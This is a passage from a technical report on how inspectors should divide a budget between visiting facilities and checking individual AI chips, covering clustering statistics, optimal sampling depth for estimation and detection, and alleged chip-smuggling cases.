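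C = n·c₁ + n·m·c₂ + t·√n

If a tour of 20 facilities costs $30,000 in travel, a tour of 80 in the same area should cost about $60,000, and travel per facility drops from $1,500 to $750. Each extra facility adds less to the travel bill as the tour grows, which favours visiting more facilities. The rule fails if inspectors go home after every visit, because travel costs then grow in proportion to the number of facilities. It is also of little use for a tour of five or six facilities on three continents.

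The first visit on a tour warns everyone else on the route, which none of these formulas account for. Baker recommends that inspections often be randomly timed and at short notice. Some nuclear agreements give inspectors access within two hours, compared with 24 hours under older ones. An inspectorate could keep some of the surprise by picking a region at random and sending separate inspectors to several facilities there on the same day. This would save less on travel than a tour would, and neighbouring facilities may share an owner or a supplier, so the second visit would probably reveal less than a visit somewhere else.

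### A cost ratio of 60

With a local auditor who spends most of an hour on each check, a visit costs $3,000 and each check costs $150, a ratio of 20. With two inspectors who fly in for a single facility and check chips at $50 each, the ratio is 230. Most routine on-site inspections would probably fall between the two. Video inspections would tend towards the lower end, and an international team that stayed a week to check a handful of chips could have a ratio well above 230.

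The running example uses a cost ratio r of 60, based on $3,000 per visit and $50 per chip check. These prices follow most directly from estimates made for AI chips, and their ratio is close to 68, the geometric mean of the range's endpoints. The best depth grows with the square root of r, so it would be about 0.6 times as large if the true ratio were 20 and about twice as large if it were 230. How strongly missing chips cluster is much less certain than the cost ratio and could change the best depth by far more.

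The figure covers only what the inspectorate spends. If the states in a treaty agreed to count operators' losses too, a ratio of 40 would be a better starting point, provided servers can be back in use within hours. Nobody has published timings from a real chip inspection, but a pilot at a few data centres could supply them fairly cheaply. The most useful measurement would be how long each server stays out of service, because longer downtime could lower the ratio from about 40 to below 3.

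## How strongly missing chips cluster within facilities

Statisticians measure clustering with the intraclass correlation, ρ. It describes how much more likely two chips at the same facility are to be both missing or both present than two chips drawn at random from the whole inventory. It is 0 if they are no more likely to match, and 1 if every facility has either all of its chips or none of them. When ρ is 1, checking one chip reveals the status of every other chip at that facility.

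The design effect is the factor by which clustering inflates the variance of an estimate. For m checks at each facility, it is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

*Cluster Optimal Sample Size for Demographic and Health Surveys* (Aliaga and Ren, 2006) credits the design effect to Leslie Kish's 1965 textbook *Survey Sampling*. The intraclass correlation is older, and Ronald Fisher gave it a chapter in his 1925 statistics textbook. Dividing the number of checks by the design effect gives the number of independently drawn chips that would provide an equally precise estimate.

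The size of the facility doesn't appear in the formula, so 100 checks are about as informative at a site with 50,000 chips as at one with 5,000. The formula assumes that inspectors visit only a small share of all facilities. If they visit 40 out of 200, the variance from differences between facilities is a fifth smaller than the formula gives.

In household surveys, ρ is usually low. Aliaga and Ren found an average of about 0.06 across selected indicators from 48 surveys, on subjects such as contraception. At that value, 100 interviews in one neighbourhood give about as much information as 14 independent ones.

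### The hundredth check

Suppose five of the 200 facilities in the running example are each missing 2,000 of their 5,000 chips, and the other 195 are missing none. An inspector visits one facility, checks ten chips and finds them all present. At a facility missing 40% of its chips, this would happen only 0.6% of the time (0.6¹⁰), so the inspector can already be nearly certain that this isn't one of the five. Ninety more checks would remove a little more doubt about this facility but reveal nothing about the other 199.

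If the inspector finds missing chips, further checks are slightly more useful. Ten checks measure the missing fraction at that facility to within about 30 percentage points, and 100 checks to within about 10. But the estimate for the whole inventory depends mainly on how many of the five affected facilities are in the sample, and extra checks at one of them don't change that.

In this case ρ is about 0.39. Ten checks at one facility are worth 2.2 independent ones, and 100 checks are worth 2.5. The hundredth check adds about 0.0004 of an independent check. However many chips the inspector checks, the total can't exceed 1/ρ, or about 2.54. In the extreme case where all members of a cluster are identical, measuring more than one has no advantage, as *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* notes for patients who share a clinic.

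If every facility had instead lost 1% of its chips, ten checks would usually turn up no missing chips, and the hundredth check would be as useful as the first.

### From a pattern of diversion to ρ

The value of 0.39 follows from the affected share P and the missing fraction f. Each chip scores 1 if it is missing and 0 if it is present. The overall missing share is Pf, and the variance of a single score is Pf(1 − Pf).

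Now draw two chips from the same randomly chosen facility. The facility is affected with probability P, and in that case each chip is missing with probability f, so both are missing with probability Pf². Two chips drawn from the whole inventory would both be missing with probability (Pf)². The difference is the covariance between chips at one facility, and dividing it by the variance gives the correlation:

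ρ = (Pf² − P²f²) / (Pf(1 − Pf)) = f(1 − P) / (1 − Pf)

This derivation is original to this report and assumes that facilities are the same size and each hold far more chips than inspectors check. If P is 2.5% and f is 40%, ρ is 0.4 × 0.975 / 0.99, or 0.39.

When few facilities are affected, ρ is close to f, because an inspector who finds a missing chip must be in an affected facility, where the next chip checked is missing with probability f. The table applies the formula to different ways of losing the same 10,000 chips.

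| Where the 10,000 chips are missing from | P | f | ρ | Independent checks that 100 checks at one facility are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 from every facility | 100% | 1% | 0 | 100 |
| 100 from each of 100 facilities | 50% | 2% | 0.01 | 50 |
| 500 from each of 20 | 10% | 10% | 0.09 | 10 |
| 1,000 from each of ten | 5% | 20% | 0.19 | 5 |
| 2,000 from each of five | 2.5% | 40% | 0.39 | 2.5 |
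| All 5,000 from each of two | 1% | 100% | 1 | 1 |

Even a correlation of ρ = 0.01, as in the second row, halves the value of 100 checks at the same facility.

Real losses would vary from one facility to the next. *Choosing a Cluster Sampling Design for Lot Quality Assurance Sampling Surveys* measures clustering in health surveys by how widely the rates in individual clusters spread around the overall rate. By the same approach, ρ is the variance of the facilities' missing shares divided by the variance of a single score. This is equivalent to using an average f weighted by the number of chips each facility has lost, so a few large losses affect ρ more than many small ones. If four facilities had each lost 2,000 chips and 100 others had each lost 20, ρ would fall only from 0.39 to 0.31, even though the number of affected facilities would rise from five to 104.

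Broken chips also lower ρ, because they are spread over every facility. At the 0.45% replacement rate, if the registry were a year behind on repairs, ρ for all missing chips would fall from 0.39 to about 0.27 even if the amount of diversion stayed the same.

### Two large cases and ten smaller ones

Nobody has published counts of missing chips by facility. The best substitute is a table in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) of twelve alleged smuggling cases from 2024 and 2025, drawn from indictments and press investigations. The cases total roughly 157,000 chips. Super Micro, with about 80,000, and Megaspeed, with 50,000, account for more than four fifths of that total. The other ten cases range from six chips to about 10,000.

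US prosecutors allege a $2.5 billion scheme to send Super Micro servers to China through a front company in Southeast Asia. They announced the arrest of a Super Micro co-founder in March 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported in May that he had pleaded not guilty. The indictment specifically alleges that $510 million worth of servers reached China. It also alleges that the front company had no capacity to store or use what it was buying, and that most of the servers it ordered for the defendants went on to China.

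Grunewald (2026) adds in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that servers worth that much would need over 100 megawatts of data centre capacity. The reported buyer is in Thailand, which has only a few hundred megawatts in total. If such a buyer had declared all its servers at one facility, f at that facility would have been between 50% and 100%.

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents out computing power, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited its sites in late 2025 and catalogued about 86,000 chips, leaving a gap of about 50,000, or 37%.

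What happened to the rest is still in dispute. Nvidia later said that it had visited more Megaspeed warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but according to Grunewald it hasn't said how many it found there. If the chips were in warehouses, nobody had smuggled them, but an inspector would still have recorded them as missing if the declaration had placed them in a data centre.

CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that Megaspeed denies smuggling and has hired a US law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips. On 23 November the Commerce Department put the company on its trade blacklist, citing a "significant risk" of diversion by the listed firms (*US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis*, 2026). A criminal investigation is under way.

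### Small cases, and small facilities

There is plenty of evidence of smuggling on a much smaller scale. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia on their way to Hong Kong and mainland China. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each. That is roughly the price of one H100 server, which was about $245,000 according to order records described in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months.

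Some cases fall between these extremes. In one, reported in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026), a company director in Singapore faces 41 charges over 917 servers, or about 7,300 chips if each server holds eight.

The market inside China also looks fragmented. Press investigations cited by Epoch AI found more than 70 distributors, many with dozens of chips each, and one seller described customers who ordered 200 or 300 at a time. But these sellers may have been splitting up chips from a few large diversions. Epoch AI warns that some chips probably appear in both the diversion cases and the reports from the Chinese market.

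ρ depends on the fraction of chips missing at each facility, so even a small case can mean a high ρ. A front company that declares 60 chips and sells them all has an f of 100%. Grunewald and Fist modelled two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy fairly small numbers of chips from resellers and re-export them. In the other, smugglers set up a working cloud company, buy in bulk and re-export a portion. The first route probably leaves small facilities almost empty, while the second leaves large facilities partly full, and both produce a high ρ. A low ρ requires a different pattern, such as staff at many ordinary data centres each taking a few chips from a large stock.

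### How far the cases can be trusted

Large schemes are probably more likely to be discovered. One broker's order for 2,400 chips, worth $120 million, was big enough to trigger an on-site inspection by Nvidia. Epoch AI also points out that catching a repeat offender can expose earlier shipments, so the record tends to include all of a long-running scheme's shipments but may omit someone who sold a single server.

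This bias could be severe. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers moved 466,000 chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The two largest cases would then account for only about 28% of the total, even if every chip in them reached China. All the undetected smuggling might have consisted of small, scattered losses. In a slightly more scattered version of the running example, one facility would lose 2,000 chips and the other 8,000 would disappear evenly from all 200 facilities. ρ would then fall to about 0.08, and 100 checks at one facility would be worth about 11 independent ones. Clustering would be much weaker, but an inspectorate that ignored it would still greatly overestimate its precision.

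Many of the allegations remain unproven, so Epoch AI's model assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion in Super Micro servers were diverted, along with between zero and 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips. At the bottom of both ranges, Super Micro would still account for 40,000 of the roughly 69,000 remaining chips.

The number of chips ordered can also be a poor guide to the number lost. Hao Global, one of the smaller cases, rests on a plea agreement. Epoch AI counts 1,776 chips as having reached China in that case, but The Wire China reports that the defendant had initially agreed to buy more than 7,000.

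A more serious weakness for choosing m is that the cases describe whole companies, while ρ depends on differences between buildings. Megaspeed had several sites. Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital's data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026) reports that one operator's facilities in Malaysia were by far the largest, but nobody has published the number of chips declared and found at each site. If the 37% shortfall were the same at every site, f would be 37%, but if some sites were complete and others empty, f would be 100%. Nvidia told US officials that it had visited eight data centre operators. Two of them said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers, which is some evidence for the second pattern.

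Either pattern implies a high ρ across a national inventory in which most other operators are honest. But 100 checks at one facility would be worth about 2.7 independent checks under the first pattern and only one under the second. Facilities can also resemble each other if one company owns them and diverts chips from several. After visiting one of these sites, inspectors would learn less from visiting a second than from visiting an unrelated facility.

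Finally, all of these cases involve smuggling for resale or for customers in China. A smuggler who has set up a front company and won a supplier's trust has good reason to push as many chips as possible through that company. A government that secretly broke an AI treaty wouldn't need a front company. It could order every data centre in the country to give up 1% of its chips and report them as broken, which would make ρ almost zero, or it could empty two facilities. The smuggling cases are weak evidence of which it would choose, especially if it knew how inspectors worked.

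### Why clean inspections can't settle the matter

Survey organisations usually take ρ from an earlier survey. Aliaga and Ren subtract one from the published design effect, then divide by one less than the number of women interviewed per cluster. In one country, a design effect of 1.80 with 33 women per cluster gave a ρ of 0.025. *Observed intra-cluster correlation coefficients in a cluster survey sample of patient encounters* uses the same formula for visits to Australian doctors. The formula works in these cases because both kinds of survey record plenty of positive and negative answers.

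A chip inspection may well find nothing missing. Every score is then zero, so there is no variance between or within facilities. The design effect is a ratio of two variances, so it would be zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Kish's formula for ρ, quoted in *Intracluster correlation coefficients for the Brazilian Multicenter Study on Preterm Birth (EMIP)*, is also undefined in this case because it divides by the total variance.

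Such a result is not evidence that ρ is low. Suppose inspectors visit 40 of the 200 facilities and check 90 chips at each. If five facilities are missing 40% of their chips, there is a 32% chance that the inspectors visit none of the five and find nothing missing. If every facility is missing 1%, a clean round is practically impossible, because all 3,600 checks would have to land on chips that are present. After a clean round, either far fewer than 10,000 chips are missing or the missing ones are concentrated in a few facilities that weren't visited, and the inspectors can't tell from the data which is true.

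A round that finds missing chips is only slightly more informative than one that finds none. If 36 of the 90 chips checked at one facility are missing and the other 39 facilities are clean, the inspectorate has a fair estimate of f at that facility and so a rough value for ρ. But that value rests on a single facility, and the next facility found with missing chips might have lost 2% of its chips or all of them.

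An inspectorate must therefore assume a value for ρ before choosing a split. For smuggling, 0.39 is a reasonable central value, close to the 37% shortfall in the Megaspeed audit and below what prosecutors' description of the Super Micro buyer would imply. The scattered-loss calculation suggests a low value of 0.08, and the high value is 1, for facilities that have lost everything. Inspectors enforcing a treaty should also consider values near zero, since a government could spread its diversion across every facility it controls.

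## The best split for estimating the share of missing chips

Survey statisticians have had a formula for choosing between breadth and depth since the 1950s. In a paper on survey costs, Steel and Clark credit the idea to Morris Hansen, William Hurwitz and William Madow, whose 1953 textbook based the number of units selected at each stage of a survey on the cost of that stage. Later accounts often cite the derivation in William Cochran's *Sampling Techniques* (1977). With the running example's prices and a ρ of 0.39, the central value for smuggling, the formula gives about ten checks per facility.

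### Deriving the rule

Let p be the missing share. If inspectors visit n facilities and check m chips at each, the natural estimate of p is the share of checked chips that turn out to be missing. Its variance is the variance for nm independent draws, multiplied by the design effect:

variance = p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / (nm)

It helps to measure the budget C in checks, so that a visit costs r and a check costs 1. The budget then pays for n = C/(r + m) facilities, and substituting this for n gives

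variance = [p(1 − p)/C] × (r + m)(1 − ρ + mρ)/m

The part in square brackets doesn't contain m. Multiplying out the rest gives four terms:

r(1 − ρ)/m + mρ + rρ + (1 − ρ)

Only the first two depend on m. The term r(1 − ρ)/m falls as m rises, because more checks share the price of each visit. The term mρ rises, because the extra checks go to chips that resemble the ones already checked. Multiplied together, these two terms always give r(1 − ρ)ρ, and two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal. Setting them equal gives the best depth:

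m = √(r(1 − ρ)/ρ)

The budget then fixes the breadth at C/(r + m).

The total budget affects how many facilities to visit, but not how deeply to check each one. For a given depth, the variance of the estimate is inversely proportional to the number of visits. The best depth therefore minimizes the cost of a visit, including its checks, multiplied by the variance from a single visit, and that product doesn't depend on the number of visits. Snijders (2001), in *Sampling*, adds that the same depth is best when the aim is to reach a required precision for the least money.

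The best depth doesn't depend on the missing share p either, although it does depend on the pattern of losses, through ρ. With only 200 facilities, the true variance is lower than the formula's by about ρp(1 − p)/200. This difference is the same for every split, so it doesn't change the best depth.

### The running example

The table applies the rule to the running example, with r = 60 and a budget of $300,000. The standard error, which is the square root of the variance, measures how far the estimate typically falls from the true figure of 10,000 missing chips. It accounts for there being only 200 facilities.

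| ρ | Best depth | Facilities visited | Share of money spent on visits | Standard error, in chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 77 | 43 | 44% | 2,200 |
| 0.05 | 34 | 63 | 64% | 3,100 |
| 0.08 | 26 | 69 | 70% | 3,600 |
| 0.39 | 10 | 85 | 86% | 5,800 |
| 1 | 1 | 98 | 98% | 7,200 |

When chips go missing in a few large batches, even the best plan spends most of its money on getting inspectors into facilities, and it gives a poor estimate. At ρ = 0.39, the standard error is 5,800 chips, more than half the number missing. If five facilities are each missing 2,000 chips, about one round of inspections in 16 would miss all five and estimate the missing share as zero.

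If a visit cost $12,000 instead of $3,000, the best depth would rise from 77 to 154 at ρ = 0.01, from 34 to 68 at ρ = 0.05, and from 10 to 19 at ρ = 0.39. Breadth would change more, with the same $300,000 covering 23 facilities instead of 85 at ρ = 0.39. If a visit cost only $750, the three best depths would fall to 39, 17 and 5.

The next table shows how the three $300,000 rounds from the start of the example would do.

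| Round | Standard error at ρ = 0.01 | Standard error at ρ = 0.39 |
|---|---|---|
| 75 facilities, 20 checks at each | 2,700 | 6,000 |
| 40 facilities, 90 checks at each | 2,200 | 8,900 |
| 20 facilities, 240 checks at each | 2,500 | 13,300 |

If losses are scattered, the choice hardly matters, and the deepest round does slightly better than the broadest. If they are clustered, the deepest round has more than twice the standard error of the broadest.

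### What a wrong depth costs

Missing the best depth by a moderate amount adds little to the inspection effort needed. At ρ = 0.05, the best depth is 34 chips per facility, and checking 17 or 68 instead would take only 11 to 12% more effort to reach the same precision.

The penalty for halving or doubling the best depth is at most 12.5%, whatever the values of r and ρ. At the best depth, the two terms that depend on m are equal. Doubling or halving m doubles one and halves the other, so their sum rises by a quarter. The other two terms don't change, and together they are at least as large as the first two, so the total rises by at most an eighth. By the same argument, being wrong by a factor of three adds at most 33%, and by a factor of four at most 56%.

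Suppose an inspectorate chooses ten checks per facility because it believes r is 60 and ρ is 0.39. If r turns out to be 20, six checks would have been best, and the inspectorate has used 6% more effort than it needed to. If r is 230, 19 checks would have been best, and the excess is 3%.

A bad guess about ρ can cost far more. An inspectorate that planned for ρ = 0.01 would check 77 chips per facility, and if ρ were really 0.39, it would spend 73% more than necessary. If it planned for 0.39 and ρ were really 0.01, it would check only ten chips per facility and spend almost two and a half times as much as necessary.

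The flatness also makes a crude cost function easier to tolerate. Steel and Clark cite the survey methodologist Robert Groves, who argued in 1989 that linear cost models are unrealistic and can distract from more important decisions. They still want designs to reflect costs, but "without being fixated on formal optimality". For chips, costs would most obviously stop being linear if inspectors were paid by the day. $300,000 would then cover 20 checks at each of 100 facilities, instead of ten at each of 85, and the standard error at ρ = 0.39 would fall from 5,800 chips to about 4,700.

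### Evidence from household surveys

Chip inspectors have no past rounds to learn from, but the Demographic and Health Surveys programme had carried out about 200 household surveys in developing countries by 2006. Its interviewers visit a sample of small areas and interview women in a sample of households in each. Aliaga and Ren (2006) checked in *Optimal Sample Sizes for Two-stage Cluster Sampling in Demographic and Health Surveys* whether the usual 20 to 30 women per area was a sensible number.

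Across eight countries, they calculated that an area cost a weighted average of 20 times as much as an interview, ranging from 10 times in Cambodia and Uganda to 52 times in Togo. The cost of an area was mainly travel and listing every household there before drawing the sample. For the share of married women who used contraception, ρ ranged from 0.023 in Togo to 0.084 in Haiti.

The best number of women per area ranged from 13 to 47. Togo and Burkina Faso had similar cost ratios, 52 and 48, but Burkina Faso's ρ was more than twice as high, and its best number was 28, compared with 47 for Togo. For a moderate ρ of about 0.06 and a moderate cost ratio of 20 to 25, Aliaga and Ren recommend about 20 women per area.

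Most of the surveys came close enough to the best number of women per area without the formula. In six of the eight countries, the confidence interval was at most 3% wider than it would have been with the best number. The exceptions were Ethiopia, at 9%, and Haiti, at 11%, where interviewers saw more than twice the best number of women in each area. Precision grows only with the square root of the budget, so Haiti's 11% wider interval is equivalent to spending about 24% more than necessary.

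The chip example has a slightly higher cost ratio than any of the eight countries and much stronger clustering. With r = 60 and the surveys' average ρ of 0.06, the best depth would be 31 chips per facility. Raising ρ to 0.39 lowers it to ten. An inspectorate that borrowed 20 from the household surveys would check twice as many chips per facility as the best plan and pay about 7% more on the straight-line prices.

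Household surveys also have to measure many things in one visit. Across 48 surveys, the average ρ was 0.01 for wanting to delay the next child and 0.22 for giving birth with medical help. At a cost ratio of 20, the best number of women would be 44 for the first question and eight for the second, but the survey can use only one number. Chip inspectors would have the same problem if they wanted to measure both the repair backlog, which calls for many checks at each facility, and diversion, which calls for more facilities. For a registry a year behind on repairs, ρ is 0.27 and the best depth is 13.

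### Where the rule stops working

The formula can give an impossible depth, and the lecture notes *Optimum Sample Sizes for Two-Stage Cluster Sampling* list the cases where this happens. If the best depth comes out below one chip, inspectors should check one chip per facility. In the running example, this occurs only when ρ is above 0.98.

If the best depth exceeds the number of chips present, inspectors should check them all. A facility with 5,000 chips would reach this limit only if ρ were practically zero, but a front company that declares 60 chips would reach it at ρ = 0.01, where the best depth is 77.

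With a large enough budget, inspectors can visit every facility. At ρ = 0.39, $700,000 pays for ten checks at each of the 200 facilities. Because every facility is included, the design is a stratified sample, and differences between facilities no longer cause sampling error. The standard error falls to about 1,700 chips, less than a third of its value at $300,000. Any extra money can buy only more checks per facility, so the depth then depends on the budget. With $1 million, inspectors could check 40 chips at every facility, which would reduce the standard error to about 900.

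The budget also has a small effect on the best depth when inspectors tour many facilities on one trip, so that travel costs grow with the square root of the number of stops. In the solution that Aliaga and Ren take from Hansen, Hurwitz and Madow, the rule stays the same, except that the visit cost includes only the travel cost added by one more stop, which is half the average travel cost per stop. The depth and the number of stops depend on each other, so Aliaga and Ren suggest starting with a guess and repeating the calculation until both stop changing. For inspectors who fly in, with a visit cost of $6,800 before travel and ρ at 0.39, the best depth is about 15 chips whether the tour has 20 stops or 80.

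Picking facilities with probability proportional to size, the usual correction when they differ in size, still works well. *Optimal two-stage sampling for mean estimation in multilevel populations when cluster size is informative* (2021) recommends it over two other designs for populations in which a cluster's size may be related to what the survey measures. Facility size and chip diversion could well be related, since small front companies may sell a larger share of their declared chips than large cloud companies do.

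### Choosing a depth when ρ is unknown

The best depth depends on a correlation that nobody has measured for chips. Designers of medical trials have a similar problem when they randomise whole clinics or villages, and one of their answers is the maximin design, which makes the worst case as good as possible. Wu, Wong and Crespi (2017), in *Maximin Optimal Designs for Cluster Randomized Trials*, describe how to find one, although their own question was how to divide clusters between two treatments. Applied to depth, the procedure is:

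1. Choose a plausible range for ρ.
2. For each possible depth, find the value of ρ in that range at which the depth does worst compared with the best design for that value.
3. Choose the depth whose worst result is the least bad.

A computer can do this by brute force. *Optimal Sample Size Calculation in Cost-Effectiveness Longitudinal Cluster Randomized Trials* (2026) sets up the same kind of search over whole numbers of clusters and people under a linear budget.

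For smuggling, ρ could plausibly be anywhere from 0.08 to 1. With r = 60, the maximin depth is 11 checks per facility. The table shows how much more inspection effort this depth and three alternatives would each need to match the precision of the best plan.

| Checks per facility | Extra cost if ρ = 0.08 | Extra cost if ρ = 0.39 | Extra cost if ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 515% | 93% | 0% |
| 11 | 17% | under 1% | 16% |
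| 26 | 0% | 13% | 41% |
| 60 | 15% | 52% | 97% |

Eleven checks would never cost more than about 17% extra, so not knowing ρ is less of a handicap than it first appears.

*Efficient design of cluster randomized and multicentre trials with unknown intraclass correlation* (2015) also recommends the shortcut of using the best design for the ρ at the midpoint of the assumed range. This works less well for chips because the range is so wide. The midpoint between 0.08 and 1 is 0.54, which gives seven checks per facility. If ρ were really 0.08, that plan would cost 43% more than the best one.

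*Efficient design of cluster randomized trials with treatment-dependent costs* uses another version of maximin, which minimises the largest possible variance instead of the largest shortfall from the best design. It suits an inspectorate that has promised a certain precision whatever the value of ρ. But at any depth above one, the variance is largest when ρ is highest, so this version plans for the strongest clustering in the range. For smuggling, that means one check per facility, which would cost six times as much as the best plan if ρ were 0.08.

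Treaty inspectors have to allow for a government that takes a few chips from each of many facilities, which would make ρ low. If ρ could be anywhere from 0.01 to 1, the maximin depth rises to 24 checks and the worst-case extra cost to 38%. If the inspectorate can't rule out a ρ of zero, it can spend half its money on visits and half on checks. The depth then equals r, so $300,000 would cover 60 checks at each of 50 facilities. This split never costs more than about twice as much as the best plan.

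## The best split for detecting a violation

Ten checks per facility is a good depth for estimating how many chips are missing, but an inspectorate that only needs to know whether a violation has occurred can usually stop sooner. One missing chip is enough, once inspectors have confirmed that it didn't break. In the central case of the running example, where five of the 200 facilities are each missing 40% of their chips, seven checks at an affected facility have a 97% chance of including a missing chip, so further checks there would seldom change whether the violation is detected.

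### Testing herds for freedom from disease

Veterinarians have worked out the closest version of this problem. A country that wants to export livestock may have to show that its herds are free of a disease. It can't test every animal, so it tests some animals in some herds. A single confirmed infection disproves the claim.

Cameron's *Principles for the Design and Conduct of Surveys* sets out the logic for fish and shellfish farms in Australia and New Zealand. The country counts as infected until a survey provides enough evidence that it is not. The surveyor first sets the design prevalence, which is the level of disease the survey should be able to detect. When disease clusters, this takes two numbers, the share of farms infected and the share of animals infected on an infected farm, which correspond to P and f. The survey must have at least a 95% chance of detecting disease at that level.

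Follow-up tests on animals that test positive make these surveys much smaller. In Cameron's fish-farm example, adding a second test cut the sample from 410 fish to 169, because the surveyors no longer had to allow for false positives.

Cameron and Baldock (1998), in *A new probability formula for surveys to substantiate freedom from disease*, provided the standard calculation and a program called FreeCalc to carry it out. A companion paper the same year extended it to two stages. Suppose d of N herds are infected, surveyors visit n of them, and testing reveals the infection in an infected herd with probability h. The chance of finding nothing is

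P(nothing found) = Σ [C(d, y) × C(N − d, n − y) / C(N, n)] × (1 − h)^y

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The part in square brackets is the chance that exactly y of the visited herds are infected, and (1 − h)^y is the chance that testing misses all of them. The sum runs over every possible y. Surveyors get h by applying the same formula to the animals within one herd, which lets them treat each herd visit as a single test that sometimes misses an infection.

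Many combinations of herds and animals give the same detection probability, so a planner can choose the cheapest. *Analysis of sampling strategies to substantiate freedom from disease in large areas* (Ziller, Selhorst and colleagues, 2002) compares two sampling schemes for a sheep disease in Germany, where most herds are small and a few are large. Under limited sampling, inspectors test the same number of animals in every herd, or the whole herd if it is smaller than that. Under individual sampling, the number varies with herd size so that every infected herd has at least a set chance of being detected.

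Kopacka's *FFD* describes a package for the statistical language R that finds the least-cost version of each scheme. Its example has 15,287 simulated flocks resembling Austria's. A visit costs 30 and a test costs 7. The survey must have a 95% chance of detecting a disease that infects 0.2% of flocks and 20% of the sheep in each infected flock, using a test that catches 90% of infections. When a fixed number of sheep is tested per flock, the cheapest survey tests five in each of 1,830 flocks and costs 109,881. Testing seven would reduce the number of flocks to 1,630 but raise the cost to 111,478.

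The cheapest plan that varies with flock size costs 122,124, about 11% more, partly because the number of animals tested in each flock must be a whole number. A plan designed for a 70% chance of discovery in each infected flock achieves 81% on average, but the package still calculates the number of flocks as if it were 70%. For data centres with thousands of chips, the two schemes are practically the same, because seven checks are about as likely to find a missing chip among 50,000 as among 5,000.

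Ausvet's *Calculate sample sizes for 2-stage freedom survey*, in the online Epitools collection, runs a similar least-cost search. The user enters the design prevalences, the relative costs, the target detection probability and a list of herds with their sizes. The calculator returns the cheapest plan and a random selection of herds to visit. An inspectorate could enter its declared facilities in place of the herds.

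### The cheapest depth for chips

No published source applies the method to AI chips, so the figures below are new calculations. They assume that a check always reveals a missing chip and that counting servers would not reveal it.

At an affected facility, m checks find at least one missing chip with probability 1 − (1 − f)^m. If only a few facilities are affected, halving this chance roughly doubles the number of visits needed. Each visit costs r + m, measured in checks, so the total cost is proportional to

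(r + m) / [1 − (1 − f)^m]

With λ = −ln(1 − f), the term (1 − f)^m becomes e^(−λm). An extra check is worthwhile as long as it raises the chance of discovery by a larger percentage than it raises the cost of the visit. The two percentages are equal when

e^(λm) = 1 + λ(r + m)

The depth appears on both sides of the equation, so finding it takes trial and error. When f is 40%, λ is 0.51. With six checks, the left side is 21 and the right side is 35. With seven, they are 36 and 35, so the best depth is about seven checks.

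For Kopacka's prices, the same equation gives about five sheep per flock. This matches the result of the package's own search, even though half of those flocks have eight sheep or fewer.

Here is what a 90% detection probability would cost at four depths, using the full formula for five affected facilities out of 200:

| Checks per facility | Chance of discovery at an affected facility | Facilities visited | Cost |
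|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 185 | $564,000 |
| 7 | 97% | 76 | $255,000 |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 74 | $296,000 |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 74 | $592,000 |

A single check at a facility with a violation misses it more than half the time, so inspectors who make only one check per facility have to visit nearly every facility. Making seven checks at each facility removes most of that problem. Going from seven checks to 20 saves only two more visits, and going from 20 to 100 doubles the total cost without saving any.

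The cost changes little near the best depth of seven checks per facility. Six or eight checks would change it by at most $1,000, and ten, the depth that suits estimation, would cost $259,000. Doing too few checks is riskier than doing too many, because three per facility would cost as much as 20.

The best number of checks per facility doesn't depend on the target detection probability, or on exactly how many facilities are affected, provided there are few. Raising the target from 90% to 95% would still mean seven checks per facility, but at 92 facilities instead of 76, for about $308,000. If every facility had lost 1% of its chips, the cheapest plan would be to check about 225 chips at a single facility, for roughly $14,000, but that plan would be almost useless if the losses were clustered at a few facilities.

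### How the depth differs from the square-root rule

The best depth for estimation follows the square-root rule. The next table compares it with the best depth for detection when five facilities are affected and the loss at each one varies.

| Share missing at each of five facilities | Chips missing in all | Best depth for detection | Best depth for estimation | Cost of 90% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
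| 100% | 25,000 | 1 | 1 | $226,000 |
| 40% | 10,000 | 7 | 10 | $255,000 |
| 20% | 5,000 | 13 | 16 | $285,000 |
| 5% | 1,250 | 34 | 34 | $418,000 |
| 1% | 250 | 92 | 78 | $927,000 |

The best number of checks per facility is similar for detection and estimation throughout, which helps an inspectorate that wants both. When losses are heavy, detection calls for fewer checks than estimation, because finding a second missing chip at the same facility improves the estimate but doesn't help detect a violation. Detection calls for slightly more checks when losses are light, because at a facility missing 1% of its chips, 78 checks would still find nothing 46% of the time.

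*A Cross-Sectional, Population-Based, Seroepidemiological Study of Rift Valley Fever*, an animal survey in Cameroon, gives a similar comparison. It based its sample size on estimating a prevalence of about 10%. It put the cost of reaching a herd at 12 times that of sampling an animal, and arrived at 15 cattle in each of 88 herds. If the aim were only to detect a disease that infected 10% of the cattle in a few herds, sampling 12 cattle per herd would be best at that cost ratio.

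The rules differ much more in how they respond to the price of a visit. At f = 40%, as the cost ratio r goes from 20 to 230, the best depth rises from five to nine checks for detection and from six to 19 for estimation. Nine checks already have a 99% chance of discovering the loss, so a longer visit adds little, however expensive the flight. An inspectorate interested only in detecting heavy losses can therefore work with a very rough estimate of its costs.

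It isn't always worth checking a facility deeply enough to be nearly certain of finding any violation there. The best depth gives a 97% chance of discovery at a facility missing 40% of its chips, but only 83% at one missing 5% and 60% at one missing 1%. Beyond the best depth, spending the money on visits to other facilities would raise the chance of detection more.

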